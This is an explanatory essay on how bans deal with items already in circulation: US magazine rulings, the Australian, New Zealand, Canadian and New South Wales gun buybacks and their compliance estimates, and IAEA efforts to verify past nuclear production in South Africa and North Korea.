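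On 29 March 2019 Benitez ruled that the state's magazine law, including its ban on sales, was unconstitutional. Californians could buy large magazines for the first time in 19 years, and shops and online dealers sold as many as they could. Benitez then suspended his ruling while the state appealed, and sales had to stop at 5 pm on 5 April. He allowed people who had bought magazines that week to keep them for the time being.

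Nobody counted the sales, but gun-rights groups and sellers have suggested totals from hundreds of thousands to more than a million. They had reason to favour a high number, because it supports the argument that such magazines are common. Even the lower figures would mean that a single week added many new magazines to a stock that the state had tried to close in 2000. Afterwards, any Californian with a newer magazine could plausibly say he had bought it that week. A court can in effect create a later cut-off date than the one legislators usually think of as fixed, and buyers have good reason to hurry if they expect the opportunity to be short.

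### The position in late 2026

Bills in Congress to restore the federal ban have kept the exemption for existing owners. The latest, the Assault Weapons Ban of 2025, went to the House Judiciary Committee that April. It would let people keep the weapons and magazines they already lawfully own. Owners could transfer an exempt weapon to another private person only through a licensed dealer, after a background check, and could not transfer exempt magazines at all. This would correct the main weakness of the 1994 law, because any private sale or import of a large magazine would be illegal whatever its age, and prosecutors would no longer have to show when it was made.

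The Supreme Court may soon decide whether governments can ban AR-15-type rifles. On 30 June 2026 it agreed to hear challenges to the bans in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and it heard them on 2 December. WPXI's *Supreme Court seems split on whether to strike down assault weapons bans* (2026) reports that four conservative justices seemed inclined to find the bans unconstitutional and the three liberals seemed likely to uphold them. That leaves Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Barrett to decide the outcome. The ruling will probably come around the end of June 2027. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court weighs assault weapons bans in a major Second Amendment showdown* (2026) reports that about a dozen states have similar bans, including Virginia, which passed one in 2026.

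Much of the argument concerned whether the rifles are in "common use". The challengers say that about 26 million people own AR-15-style rifles. In 1994 Americans owned perhaps 1.5 million assault weapons of all kinds. The two categories differ, but the stock almost certainly grew enormously after the federal ban expired. If the Court accepts the challengers' test, the number of items already in private hands will determine whether a legislature may restrict them.

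In *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether there is a right to possess AR-15-type and similar semiautomatic rifles, so its ruling may not settle the law on magazines, on which lower courts disagree. The Ninth Circuit upheld California's magazine ban in March 2025 (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *An Update on Challenges to State Assault Weapon and Magazine Bans*). In July 2026 the Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's bans on both assault weapons and magazines. This was the first time a federal appeals court had rejected a state assault weapons ban, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court rules that New Jersey's assault weapons ban is unconstitutional* (2026).

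The challengers in the California case, *Duncan v. Bonta*, have asked the Supreme Court to resolve that disagreement. Their petition also asks whether a state that makes people give up lawfully acquired magazines must compensate them, according to SCOTUSblog's *Petitions We're Watching*. The justices had not acted on the petition by the end of June 2026, and in August the challengers filed a further brief pointing to the New Jersey decision, as AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Split Could Push California Magazine Ban Before Supreme Court* (2026) reports. One challenger, the California Rifle & Pistol Association, predicts in *HUGE NEWS! SCOTUS Takes Up “What Is An Arm?* (2026) that a clear ruling on rifles would lead the Court to send the magazine case back to the Ninth Circuit.

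## Compulsory buybacks in Australia and New Zealand

Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019 each responded to a mass shooting by banning guns that people already owned, requiring owners to hand them in, and compensating them. Congress had avoided this step in 1994. Such a scheme would leave almost no legacy stock if everyone complied, so its success depends on the share of banned guns handed in. Neither government could reliably calculate that share, because most of the guns had never been counted.

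### How the Australian scheme worked

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. On 10 May federal, state and territory police ministers agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns. They had discussed most of the same measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without agreeing, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The ban made exceptions for some occupations, such as farming and pest control, but none for guns bought before a certain date, so police didn't need to establish a gun's age.

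Australia's states make their own gun laws, so each passed its own ban, set its own penalties for keeping a banned gun, and ran its own collection. Most collections began on 1 October 1996 and finished on 30 September 1997. The federal government wrote the common guidelines and paid for the buybacks.

Australia's constitution requires the federal parliament, but not the state parliaments, to pay "just terms", which normally means fair compensation. It is debatable whether this duty would have applied to state bans that the federal government had designed and funded. The ministers avoided the question by agreeing from the start to pay fair compensation. American owners, by contrast, would have had to rely on unsettled case law on takings.

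The federal parliament increased the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps pay for public health care, by 0.2% of income for one year to raise about A$500 million. Someone with a taxable income of A$30,000 paid an extra A$60. Owners received about A$304 million in compensation, and the states received A$57 million for running the scheme. The government also set aside A$4 million for publicity. Dealers could claim for lost business, and 480 claims were still pending when the scheme closed.

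Officials set prices for about 340 gun models, new and used, from magazine advertisements, importers' price lists and the advice of leading retailers. They wanted one list for the whole country so that owners would not take their guns to whichever state paid most. Dealers received the published retail price as it stood on 1 March 1996, eight weeks before the Port Arthur massacre. Using an earlier price makes it harder to profit by buying stock after a ban becomes likely and selling it to the government.

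Most owners seem to have accepted the prices. In a survey by the Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia, about two-thirds of the members who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they received.

### What else the money attracted

Because older guns were not exempt, nobody gained by passing off a new gun as old. But a buyback gives people a reason to pass off ineligible items as eligible for payment. Australian officials had planned only for the newly banned guns, but people also brought in machine guns, grenade launchers and other weapons that state laws already prohibited. The federal office in charge told the states that it would pay for these too, although the law did not authorise the payments.

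The Australian National Audit Office estimated that at least A$7.5 million of the compensation, only about 2.5% of the total, went on weapons and parts outside the law's definition. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and a dealer in Tasmania received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine gun parts. Many of the weapons outside the definition were more dangerous than the ones the scheme was meant to collect, but nobody had budgeted for them, and parliament had to pass a second act in October 1997 to cover the payments. The states also paid different amounts for the same kind of weapon.

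### What share of Australia's banned guns came in

Owners surrendered about 640,000 banned guns and were paid an average of roughly A$475 per gun. Some later counts are slightly higher, and the Attorney-General's Department gave a figure of almost 650,000.

Before the scheme began, officials added up the states' estimates to get a total of about 1.5 million guns of the banned types. If that total was right, owners surrendered 43% of them. But some states had no register, and the officials acknowledged that parts of their estimate were uncertain. Published estimates of the share surrendered range from 40% to 80%, which implies an original stock of between 800,000 and 1.6 million.

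The department also commissioned a survey in July 1996, which indicated that at least 467,000 people owned a banned gun. If there were 1.5 million such guns, these owners had more than three each on average. That seems high, because 1.2 million licensed Australians held 2.5 million guns of all kinds at the end of the buyback, or about two each (Browne and Tidswell, 1997, *Upset by Lone Gunman's Killing Spree, Australians Turn in Weapons*).

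South Australia provides a rough check. About 34,000 licence holders there surrendered 52,365 guns, or 1.5 each, according to The Advertiser's *End to Gun Buyback Chase* (1999). If the 467,000 owners in the survey had the same number on average, Australians owned about 720,000 banned guns and surrendered nearly 90% of them. This probably overstates compliance, because some owners would have handed in one gun and kept another, and some would not have admitted to an interviewer that they had one. The department thought the survey unreliable because few people understood the new laws at the time.

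The department set no target, saying nobody knew the total. The audit office replied that a properly designed survey could have produced a better estimate, and that the scheme was hard to judge without a target. That criticism seems fair, because a survey before the ban would have cost little compared with A$304 million, and owners had less reason to lie then than afterwards.

Some banned guns remained. The Advertiser reported in January 1999 that South Australian police had ended their two-year search for them with hundreds still in circulation. In Tasmania, owners had handed in 34,564 newly illegal guns by mid-1998. *Gun Control in Tasmania* (Blake, 2005) reports that people there surrendered more than 5,600 further guns of all kinds in the three years after 2001.

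### Why studies of Australian gun deaths disagree

Gun deaths in Australia fell after 1996, but they were already falling, so researchers disagree about how much the new laws contributed. Four studies from 2006 to 2010 used different methods.

Simon Chapman and three colleagues counted 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the decade after. They also found that gun deaths fell at least twice as fast after the reforms as before. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran projected the pre-reform trends forward and compared the projections with what happened. They found a possible effect only on gun suicides, and were cautious about that because suicides by other methods had changed too.

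Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, used structural break tests, which look for a point where the level or trend of a data series changes. They found little evidence of an effect. Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill found that gun deaths fell more in states where owners surrendered more guns per person, and estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar in size but much less certain.

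Different statistical tests can lead to different conclusions from the same death counts. Suppose a country has 600 gun deaths a year and the number is falling by 3% a year. If a new law doubles the rate of decline to 6%, there will be 323 deaths in the tenth year instead of 442. In the first year the difference is only 18 deaths, which is less than the normal year-to-year variation, so a test that looks for a clear break could easily miss it. A comparison of trends would detect the change, but its estimate of the law's effect would include the effect of anything else that sped up the decline.

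Leigh and Neill's design seems the most informative about the buyback itself, because comparing states rules out causes that affected the whole country equally. But Australia has only eight states and territories, so one unusual state can change the result. The other studies mostly test the whole package of reforms. The package also required owners to register every gun, store it securely and prove a genuine reason for having it, as *The main reforms* describes.

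The evidence on mass shootings is harder to dismiss. If attacks had continued at 13 every 18 years and occurred independently, the chance of a decade without one would have been less than 1 in 1,000. But attacks can inspire others, so they may come in clusters, which would make a long gap more likely.

### New Zealand stops sales in six days

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later, the government reclassified many semi-automatic guns as "military-style semi-automatics" through an Order in Council, a regulation that ministers can make without a vote in Parliament. Since 1992, owning guns in that class had required a special police endorsement on the owner's licence, so from the day of the order, people with only an ordinary licence could no longer lawfully buy the reclassified guns.

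The order was meant to prevent a rush to buy guns while Parliament prepared a ban, and it did not take guns from anyone. The American debate of 1994 had set off a surge of stockpiling, but buyers in New Zealand had less than a week to stock up. Ministers could act this fast because a 2012 law had widened the power to add guns to the restricted class by regulation, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). A government without such a power would have had to wait for legislation.

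Parliament passed the ban on 11 April, less than four weeks after the attacks, and it took effect the next day. An amnesty protected owners from prosecution while they disposed of their guns, and the police paid compensation from 20 June to 20 December. After that, anyone who kept a banned gun without permission faced up to five years in prison.

### Prices, collection and alterations in New Zealand

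The accounting firm KPMG set a base price for each model from its market value just before March 2019. Owners received 95% of the base price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used gun and 25% for one in poor condition. Assessors put 58% of the guns in the top category and 2% in the lowest. The price list grew from 314 models to 454 because officials kept learning of guns they had not known were in the country.

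The police held 605 collection events, mostly in halls and stadiums. An event usually needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. Assessors examined each gun, and a machine then bent it in three places so it could never fire again. Owners could also use police stations or one of 43 dealers' shops, and the police visited owners with large collections. People without a licence could hand in guns without being prosecuted, but received no money. About 9% of the guns came in this way.

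Owners could keep some guns. From mid-September, an approved gunsmith could permanently alter some models to comply with the new law, for example by reducing the number of rounds they could fire. The police contributed up to NZ$300. Gunsmiths had altered 2,717 guns by the time the scheme closed, and still had 1,208 applications to complete in February 2020. More owners might have chosen this if the police had offered it sooner, but New Zealand did not regulate gunsmiths, so officials first had to find and approve suitable ones. Some owners, such as pest controllers and collectors, could apply to keep their guns unaltered, and the police had received 1,750 such applications by February.

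New Zealand, like Australia, had to guard against false claims. Dealers received only the wholesale price for their stock, while private owners received closer to the retail price, so a dealer could make more money by presenting stock as personal property. The police meant to keep dealers out of the public events, but the check failed at first, and about a fifth of dealers handed in guns there as their own. KPMG also had to price parts so that owners could not earn more by dismantling a gun.

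New Zealand police expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation. They had estimated that administration would cost NZ$18 million, using limited information from Australia, but it cost up to NZ$35 million. In total, the scheme cost about NZ$2,500 for each gun that the police collected or gunsmiths altered. This is several times the Australian figure, though the two countries banned different mixes of guns more than 20 years apart.

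### What share of New Zealand's banned guns came in

When the scheme closed, the police had collected roughly 56,000 guns and 190,000 parts. By 13 February 2020 their provisional count had reached 61,332 guns, including altered guns and some dealers' stock. The Office of the Auditor-General concluded that the police had managed the scheme well, but could not determine what share of the banned guns that count represented or whether the scheme had been worth the money.

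New Zealand once registered ordinary rifles and shotguns. A check in 1973 found errors in 66% of the register's entries, and officials later decided a paper register was not worth its cost. From 1983 the country licensed owners instead, so the police knew who could have guns but not which guns most of them had.

The police therefore estimated the number of banned guns. They assumed that the law banned between 5% and 20% of about 759,000 rifles and 1% or 2% of about 379,000 shotguns, then added the 13,175 military-style guns in their records. This gave a range of 54,910 to 172,525. Two weeks later they applied the 5% to 20% range to a rounded total of 1.2 million guns.

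| Police estimate | Banned guns in the country | Share collected or altered (61,332 guns) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019, low | 54,910 | 112% |
| April 2019, low | 60,000 | 102% |
| March 2019, high | 172,525 | 36% |
| April 2019, high | 240,000 | 26% |

If the count of surrendered guns is correct, both low estimates must be wrong, because owners cannot surrender more guns than exist. The high estimates could still be right, so compliance may have been anywhere from about a quarter to nearly complete. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the assumed percentages rather than the count.

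The police asked the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research to examine the estimates. The institute had medium confidence in the total number of guns but low confidence in the share that the law banned. Import records used categories that did not match the ban, and an owner could move a gun into or out of a restricted class by changing a part. For instance, fitting a larger magazine could turn a semi-automatic rifle into a military-style one, and the law had not regulated those magazines.

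The opposition National Party argued that the police should have reconciled their import records with those of the customs service. In Scoop's *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent*, the party's police spokesman compared the 57,716 guns handed in with the estimates of up to 240,000 and concluded that the scheme had failed. The range of estimates supports neither that conclusion nor a claim of success. The institute thought better use of existing data would improve the estimates but still leave confidence in the number of banned guns low.

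The police could account for a much larger share of the guns they already had on record. By 20 February 2020, owners had handed in 10,009 of the 15,037 recorded military-style guns, and another 4,211 were going through the process for dealers, permits or special valuations. Together these made up 95% of the total, and the police were following up the remaining 817. Even these records were imperfect, since the total had ranged from 13,175 to 15,037 at different times.

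If the highest estimate of the whole stock is right, owners surrendered or altered only about 23% of the banned guns that the police had no record of. The gap in compliance between recorded and unrecorded guns might be smaller than this suggests, but registration very probably helped. Owners of recorded guns knew that the police had their names, and the police telephoned them. These owners had also passed extra checks to get their endorsement, which may have made them more willing to comply. Estimates of compliance were much lower in Connecticut and New York, which asked owners to register guns for the first time after a ban.

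### New Zealand's new register and law

New Zealand has since created a gun register, which should give a future government a better count to start from. Parliament replaced the 1983 Arms Act on 29 July 2026 (New Zealand Government, *Better firearm laws locked and loaded*, 2026). Most of the new act came into force on 23 September, when an independent regulator took over licensing from the police (New Zealand Government, *New firearms system takes effect*, 2026). The rest will take effect by February 2028.

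Nicole McKee, the minister behind the reform, was a spokeswoman for gun owners in 2019, and opponents had feared she would undo the ban. The Otago Daily Times' *So near but so far from unanimity on firearms reform* quotes an opposition member who voted against the bill but acknowledged that it kept the register and the limits on the more powerful, centrefire semi-automatics.

### Australia's second buyback

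The 1996 reforms banned certain types of gun, but licensed Australians could still buy others, and many did. *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (Outlook India, 2026) reports a record 4.1 million guns in the country in 2025, including more than 1.1 million in New South Wales. That is about 64% more than the 2.5 million that licensed owners held in 1997. Australia's population grew by nearly half over that period, so the number of guns per person rose much less. Still, removing a legacy stock does not keep the installed base small if buyers can replace the banned items with legal ones.

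On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. They used legally obtained guns, including a straight-pull rifle, which is reloaded by pulling the bolt straight back and so can be fired faster than an ordinary bolt-action rifle. The 1996 ban did not cover straight-pull rifles because they do not load themselves. New South Wales has now put them and several similar designs in a much more restricted class, which creates a new legacy stock of guns that people bought lawfully after the 1996 ban.

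The new buyback is mainly meant to reduce the number of guns each person has. New South Wales decided to limit recreational hunters to four guns, and farmers, sport shooters and some professionals to ten. The federal government's planned nationwide scheme stalled because governments disagreed about who would pay and how to run it, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). In 1996 the federal government covered the whole cost through the levy.

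By December 2026, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined the gun buyback that followed the Bondi Beach attack. The territory is small, with 23,000 guns and just over 7,000 licence holders, according to Khaleej Times' *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026).

New South Wales began collecting guns on 2 November. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that after a month owners had surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946. The two figures together are about 1% of the guns in the state. The premier had said that hundreds of thousands could be handed in. The early figures are low partly because there were too few places to hand guns in. Only six police stations accepted them at first, and all their appointments were full, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback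 begins in New South Wales*. Another 34 stations were to begin taking bookings in December.

Owners also have reasons to wait. The new limits apply to people buying guns, but the government has not yet applied them to people who already own more than the limit, so surrender is voluntary for now. Payments run from A$450 to A$1,000 per gun, and a second phase in 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones. The state's opposition says it would exempt farmers and sport shooters from the limits if elected. Someone with six hunting rifles could reasonably wait to see whether the law will ever require him to give up two.

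### Canada's delayed compensation

Canada's scheme has taken much longer. In May 2020 the federal government banned about 1,500 types of gun, including the AR-15, and later orders brought the number to about 2,500. An amnesty let owners keep the guns, but not use them normally, until the government arranged compensation. Individuals could not apply for it nationwide until January 2026.

Participation was voluntary, but all owners had to comply with the ban. Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026) required owners who wanted payment to declare their guns by 31 March. Anyone who missed the deadline would have to surrender, export or permanently disable their guns without compensation, or face prosecution once the amnesty ended. The government set aside C$248.6 million for individuals, enough for about 136,000 guns at an average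 of roughly C$1,800, according to Western Standard's *Liberals begin national gun grab program for individuals, Quebec first to participate*.

An earlier pilot had collected only 25 guns, and several provinces opposed the scheme, according to *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (Global News, 2026). But when the national scheme opened, owners declared 22,251 guns in the first week, according to *Feds say more than 22,000 firearms reported in first week* (Bronskill, 2026), and over 68,000 by the deadline. Businesses claimed for more than 61,900 guns, on top of over 12,000 that the government had collected from them earlier, according to *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (Public Safety Canada, 2026).

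Individuals therefore declared half of the 136,000 guns that the government had budgeted for. That figure is the number of guns the money would cover, so the result does not show that half of the owners complied. Canada abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so officials had no complete list of the guns they banned eight years later. In October, Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) put the share surrendered at 41%, but any such percentage depends on an estimate of the total. Some declared guns may also not have been collected. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* cites a government disclosure of payouts that would cover about 32,000 guns at the budgeted average, although the disclosure does not say over what period they were made.

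In March 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. The government then extended the amnesty from 30 October until 90 days after the court's ruling, which it expects in 2027. It did not give the compensation programme the same extension. *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026) reports that the minister responsible said in late October that the programme was nearly over. Owners who held out can keep their guns without fear of prosecution until the amnesty ends. If the court upholds the ban, they will then have to give them up, probably without payment, at least seven years after the government first prohibited them.

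## Nuclear material produced before inspectors arrived

Nobody had counted the banned guns in Australia and New Zealand beforehand, so neither country could work out what share owners had surrendered. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when a country agrees to inspection after it has already made plutonium or enriched uranium, and they can leave much less unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

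Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and bomb designers usually want about 90%. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a country that wants to use it must chemically separate it from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing.

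### Correct and complete declarations

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires all its members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. These are the accounting rules and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A country entering the system sends the IAEA an initial report listing all its nuclear material subject to safeguards. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), the IAEA then uses the report to set up an inventory for the whole country and keeps it up to date.

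Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is there in the stated amounts, by counting containers, weighing them and analysing samples. It is much harder to check that a declaration is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out, because inspectors cannot measure material they have not been shown. They have to estimate how much the country could have made since production began, subtract what it used or lost, and compare the result with what it declared. They need old operating records for this, but the standard agreement requires countries to keep records for only five years.

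### South Africa's enrichment records

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and submitted its initial report that October. The report listed a large amount of previously undeclared HEU. Outside observers concluded that the material came from a weapons programme, but Kelley notes that South Africa did not have to explain its source or purpose. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

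IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the first attempt. All the HEU came from a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, which made it between January 1978 and November 1989. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records, but the inspectors considered these insufficient and also obtained its accounting records, its electricity consumption figures since 1980, and records of nuclear material moved between plants, including imports. An enrichment plant uses a lot of power, so a secret production run should show up in the electricity figures even if someone has altered the product records. Many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, and the inspectors were fortunate that nobody had thrown them away.

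The records were consistent with one another and with the declared output of enriched uranium. But when the team calculated a uranium-235 balance, it found an "apparent discrepancy". An enrichment plant only divides the incoming uranium into an enriched product and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium, known as tails, so the uranium-235 in the product and the tails should add up to the amount in the feed. If the tails contain less than they should, some of the missing uranium-235 may be in undeclared product.

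The IAEA did not publish the size of the discrepancy. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructed it from figures released by South African officials and a figure for the tails that he obtained elsewhere. The plant had produced 370,643 kilograms of tails. The feed contained 0.711% uranium-235 and the tails contained 0.456% on average, so the plant had extracted about 2.55 kilograms of uranium-235 per tonne of tails, or roughly 945 kilograms in all. Cochran then allowed for tails from start-up periods, when the plant had no product yet, and for the reactor fuel it made.

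| Cochran's estimates | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| HEU that the plant should have made, apart from reactor fuel | 758 |
| HEU that South Africa presumably declared | about 662 |
| Discrepancy | 88 to 105 |
| Uncertainty in the calculated amount (two standard deviations) | 526 |

The discrepancy equaled about four significant quantities, but the uncertainty was five times as large. Plant managers had measured the valuable enriched product carefully and given little attention to the tails, which were worth almost nothing. The tails sat in some 600 cylinders, filled in layers whose uranium-235 content varied from 0.2% to 0.6%. South Africa put the standard deviation of the average at 0.071 percentage points. For 370,643 kilograms of tails, that is 263 kilograms of uranium-235, or 526 kilograms at two standard deviations.

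The discrepancy would disappear if the tails contained 0.482% uranium-235 instead of 0.456%. That difference is only about a third of a standard deviation, so the figures gave no good reason to think South Africa had hidden anything. They could not rule it out either, because the measurement error was large enough to hide the loss of material for several bombs. Cochran pointed out that a better measurement of the tails might just as easily increase the discrepancy as reduce it.

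His estimate of the discrepancy is fairly rough. South African officials had said that the uncertainty was more than five times the discrepancy, which gives the upper figure of 105 kilograms. The lower figure comes from his assumption that they would have said "six times" if that had been true.

### What the declaration had not revealed

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had completed six and made the uranium core of a seventh. Workers had melted down the cores and returned the uranium to the civilian nuclear corporation by September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect.

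The 1992 team had found no evidence that the list of material or facilities was incomplete. It had visited a military site at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert, where it saw a metal building that the air force was said to use as a store and workshop, and found no sign of nuclear testing. South Africa had drilled two shafts there for underground tests but never used them. The inspectors' finding was accurate, but it left out the shafts, which were the most important fact about the site. The initial report had likewise listed the uranium without mentioning the bombs it came from.

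Inspectors returned to the plant's records, this time with the history of the weapons programme as well. They examined thousands of documents, including some on plant shutdowns and on chemical losses peculiar to its unusual process. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that this had substantially reduced the discrepancy. The agency also estimated how much HEU the plant could have made, given how it had run, and found the result consistent with the declaration. This estimate was a useful second check because it relied less on the poorly measured tails.

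Accounts differ on how the question was settled. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes the improvement to counting HEU from the weapons programme that South Africa had not previously reported. But the IAEA found that all the HEU supplied to the programme was already back under civilian control and subject to safeguards when the agreement took effect. The IAEA's account seems more likely to be right, since its inspectors had audited the transfer records.

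Those records survived, but De Klerk ordered the destruction of the weapons documents on 17 March 1993, and workers finished the day before his announcement. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into experimental devices, because officials regarded it as ordinary metal. Kelley, who investigated the weapons side of the programme for the IAEA, concludes that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. The IAEA later lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa, and some were shredded after they turned up in 2008.

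*Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) later estimated that the country had produced about 990 kilograms of HEU, enriched to 68% on average and containing about 670 kilograms of uranium-235. Only 478 kilograms of the HEU went to the weapons programme. Most of the rest went into reactor fuel or was intended for it. This helps explain the gap that had troubled Cochran between the six bombs South Africa declared and the twelve or so that Cochran calculated it had enough material to build.

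Measurement of the small amounts left in thousands of waste drums continued until 2012. The IAEA first stated in 2010, 19 years after the initial report, that all of South Africa's nuclear material was accounted for and in peaceful use. Albright estimated that South Africa had somewhat more than 800 kilograms of HEU in 1991 and still had 700 to 750 kilograms at the end of 2014, although much of that was in spent fuel or in waste from making medical isotopes. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stock of HEU falls only when someone uses it, dilutes it or sends it abroad.

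### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea's initial report, in May 1992, listed about 90 grams of plutonium, around one-ninetieth of a significant quantity. The government said it had separated this plutonium in a single experiment in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors could easily confirm that the 90 grams existed. To test whether there had been more, they wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant and analysed the traces of plutonium.

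The traces could be dated because plutonium contains a natural clock:

1. A reactor makes several isotopes of plutonium, including a little plutonium-241.
2. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the other elements in the fuel, including americium. Freshly separated plutonium therefore contains almost no americium.
3. Plutonium-241 then decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years.
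4. A laboratory measures *R*, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241. The time since separation, in years, is 14.3 × ln(1 + *R*) ÷ ln 2.

| Years since separation | Americium-241 atoms per 100 atoms of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 |

*Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) lists the same ratio among the measurements that could date the plutonium in an exploded bomb. Investigators don't need to know how much plutonium there was to start with, so the method works as well on a speck from a wall as on a kilogram.

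If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, in early 1990, every sample taken in mid-1992 should have contained about 12 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241. Instead the samples had different ages, which pointed to at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Imperfect separation can leave some americium behind, but that only makes a sample look older than it is. Mixing material from different campaigns gives an age in between, so it would tend to hide campaigns rather than create false ones. The isotopes in the reprocessing waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had presented, which suggested that more waste and more plutonium existed elsewhere.

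This was strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but it could not show how much was missing. Traces from three campaigns look much the same whether the campaigns yielded grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The waste from reprocessing would have helped narrow the estimate, because it contains most of the other substances produced in the fuel. Satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden waste at two sites near Yongbyon.

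In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. Special inspections let the agency go beyond the places a country has declared, but Kelley writes that it has in practice forfeited this power by hardly ever using it. He counts only two uses, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea. North Korea refused the inspection and announced in March that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

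North Korea destroyed much of the remaining evidence in May and June 1994, when operators removed all of the reactor's fuel rods, about 8,000, without keeping track of where each had been. Inspectors had wanted to set aside selected rods, because the composition of each would show how long it had been in the core. If North Korea had replaced the fuel in 1989, as the Americans suspected, the rods would be too young to be the original fuel. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) gives North Korea as an example of a country that broke away before inspectors could apply the usual methods, and left them with no information about the plutonium it had produced.

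An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the reactor and postponed the question of past production. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA on that question until it was about to receive the main parts of two new reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, before North Korea had to do so. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The IAEA never carried out the special inspection of the two sites, and the size of the original stock remains unknown.

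Both countries' declarations were at least partly true, but the inspectors resolved the South African case because the government opened its records and let them go where they asked. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American government laboratory PNNL, traces the 1997 Additional Protocol to experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. This voluntary agreement gives the IAEA more power to ask questions and visit suspicious facilities, which makes new secret work easier to find but cannot restore lost records.

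### Reading past production from a reactor

Some evidence of past production is difficult to destroy without dismantling the plant. The physicist Steve Fetter called the search for it "nuclear archaeology". In *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993), he proposed measuring long-lived radioactive isotopes in the permanent parts of a reactor to estimate how many neutrons had struck them. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, so that estimate indicates how much plutonium the reactor could have made over its life.

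The most developed version of the method uses graphite. Many reactors built to make plutonium, including the one at Yongbyon, contain a large stack of graphite that slows neutrons down. Operators replace the fuel many times, but the graphite stays. It contains traces of other elements, such as boron. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into another element, while boron-11 absorbs very few, so the proportion of boron-10 falls as the reactor runs. Analysts measure the ratio of the two isotopes, so they don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained. In a reactor that has run for a long time, little boron-10 is left, so analysts use elements whose isotope ratios change more slowly, such as titanium.

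Technicians drill small samples from many parts of the core, and a computer model uses the isotope ratio in each sample to estimate how much plutonium was made nearby. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* notes that this method gives the cumulative total directly, whereas measurements of spent fuel also require information about how the reactor ran. In a 1990s test on a British power reactor, the estimate came within a few per cent of the reactor's lifetime output.

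An error of 3% on a small reactor that made 50 kilograms of plutonium is 1.5 kilograms, well below a significant quantity. For a country that made 100 tonnes, the same error is 3 tonnes, or 375 significant quantities. The method also requires access to the core, and it shows how much plutonium a reactor made but not where the plutonium went. Researchers have proposed similar measurements for reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) is part of newer work that tries to reconstruct a reactor's history from reprocessing waste, the kind of evidence that inspectors sought in North Korea.

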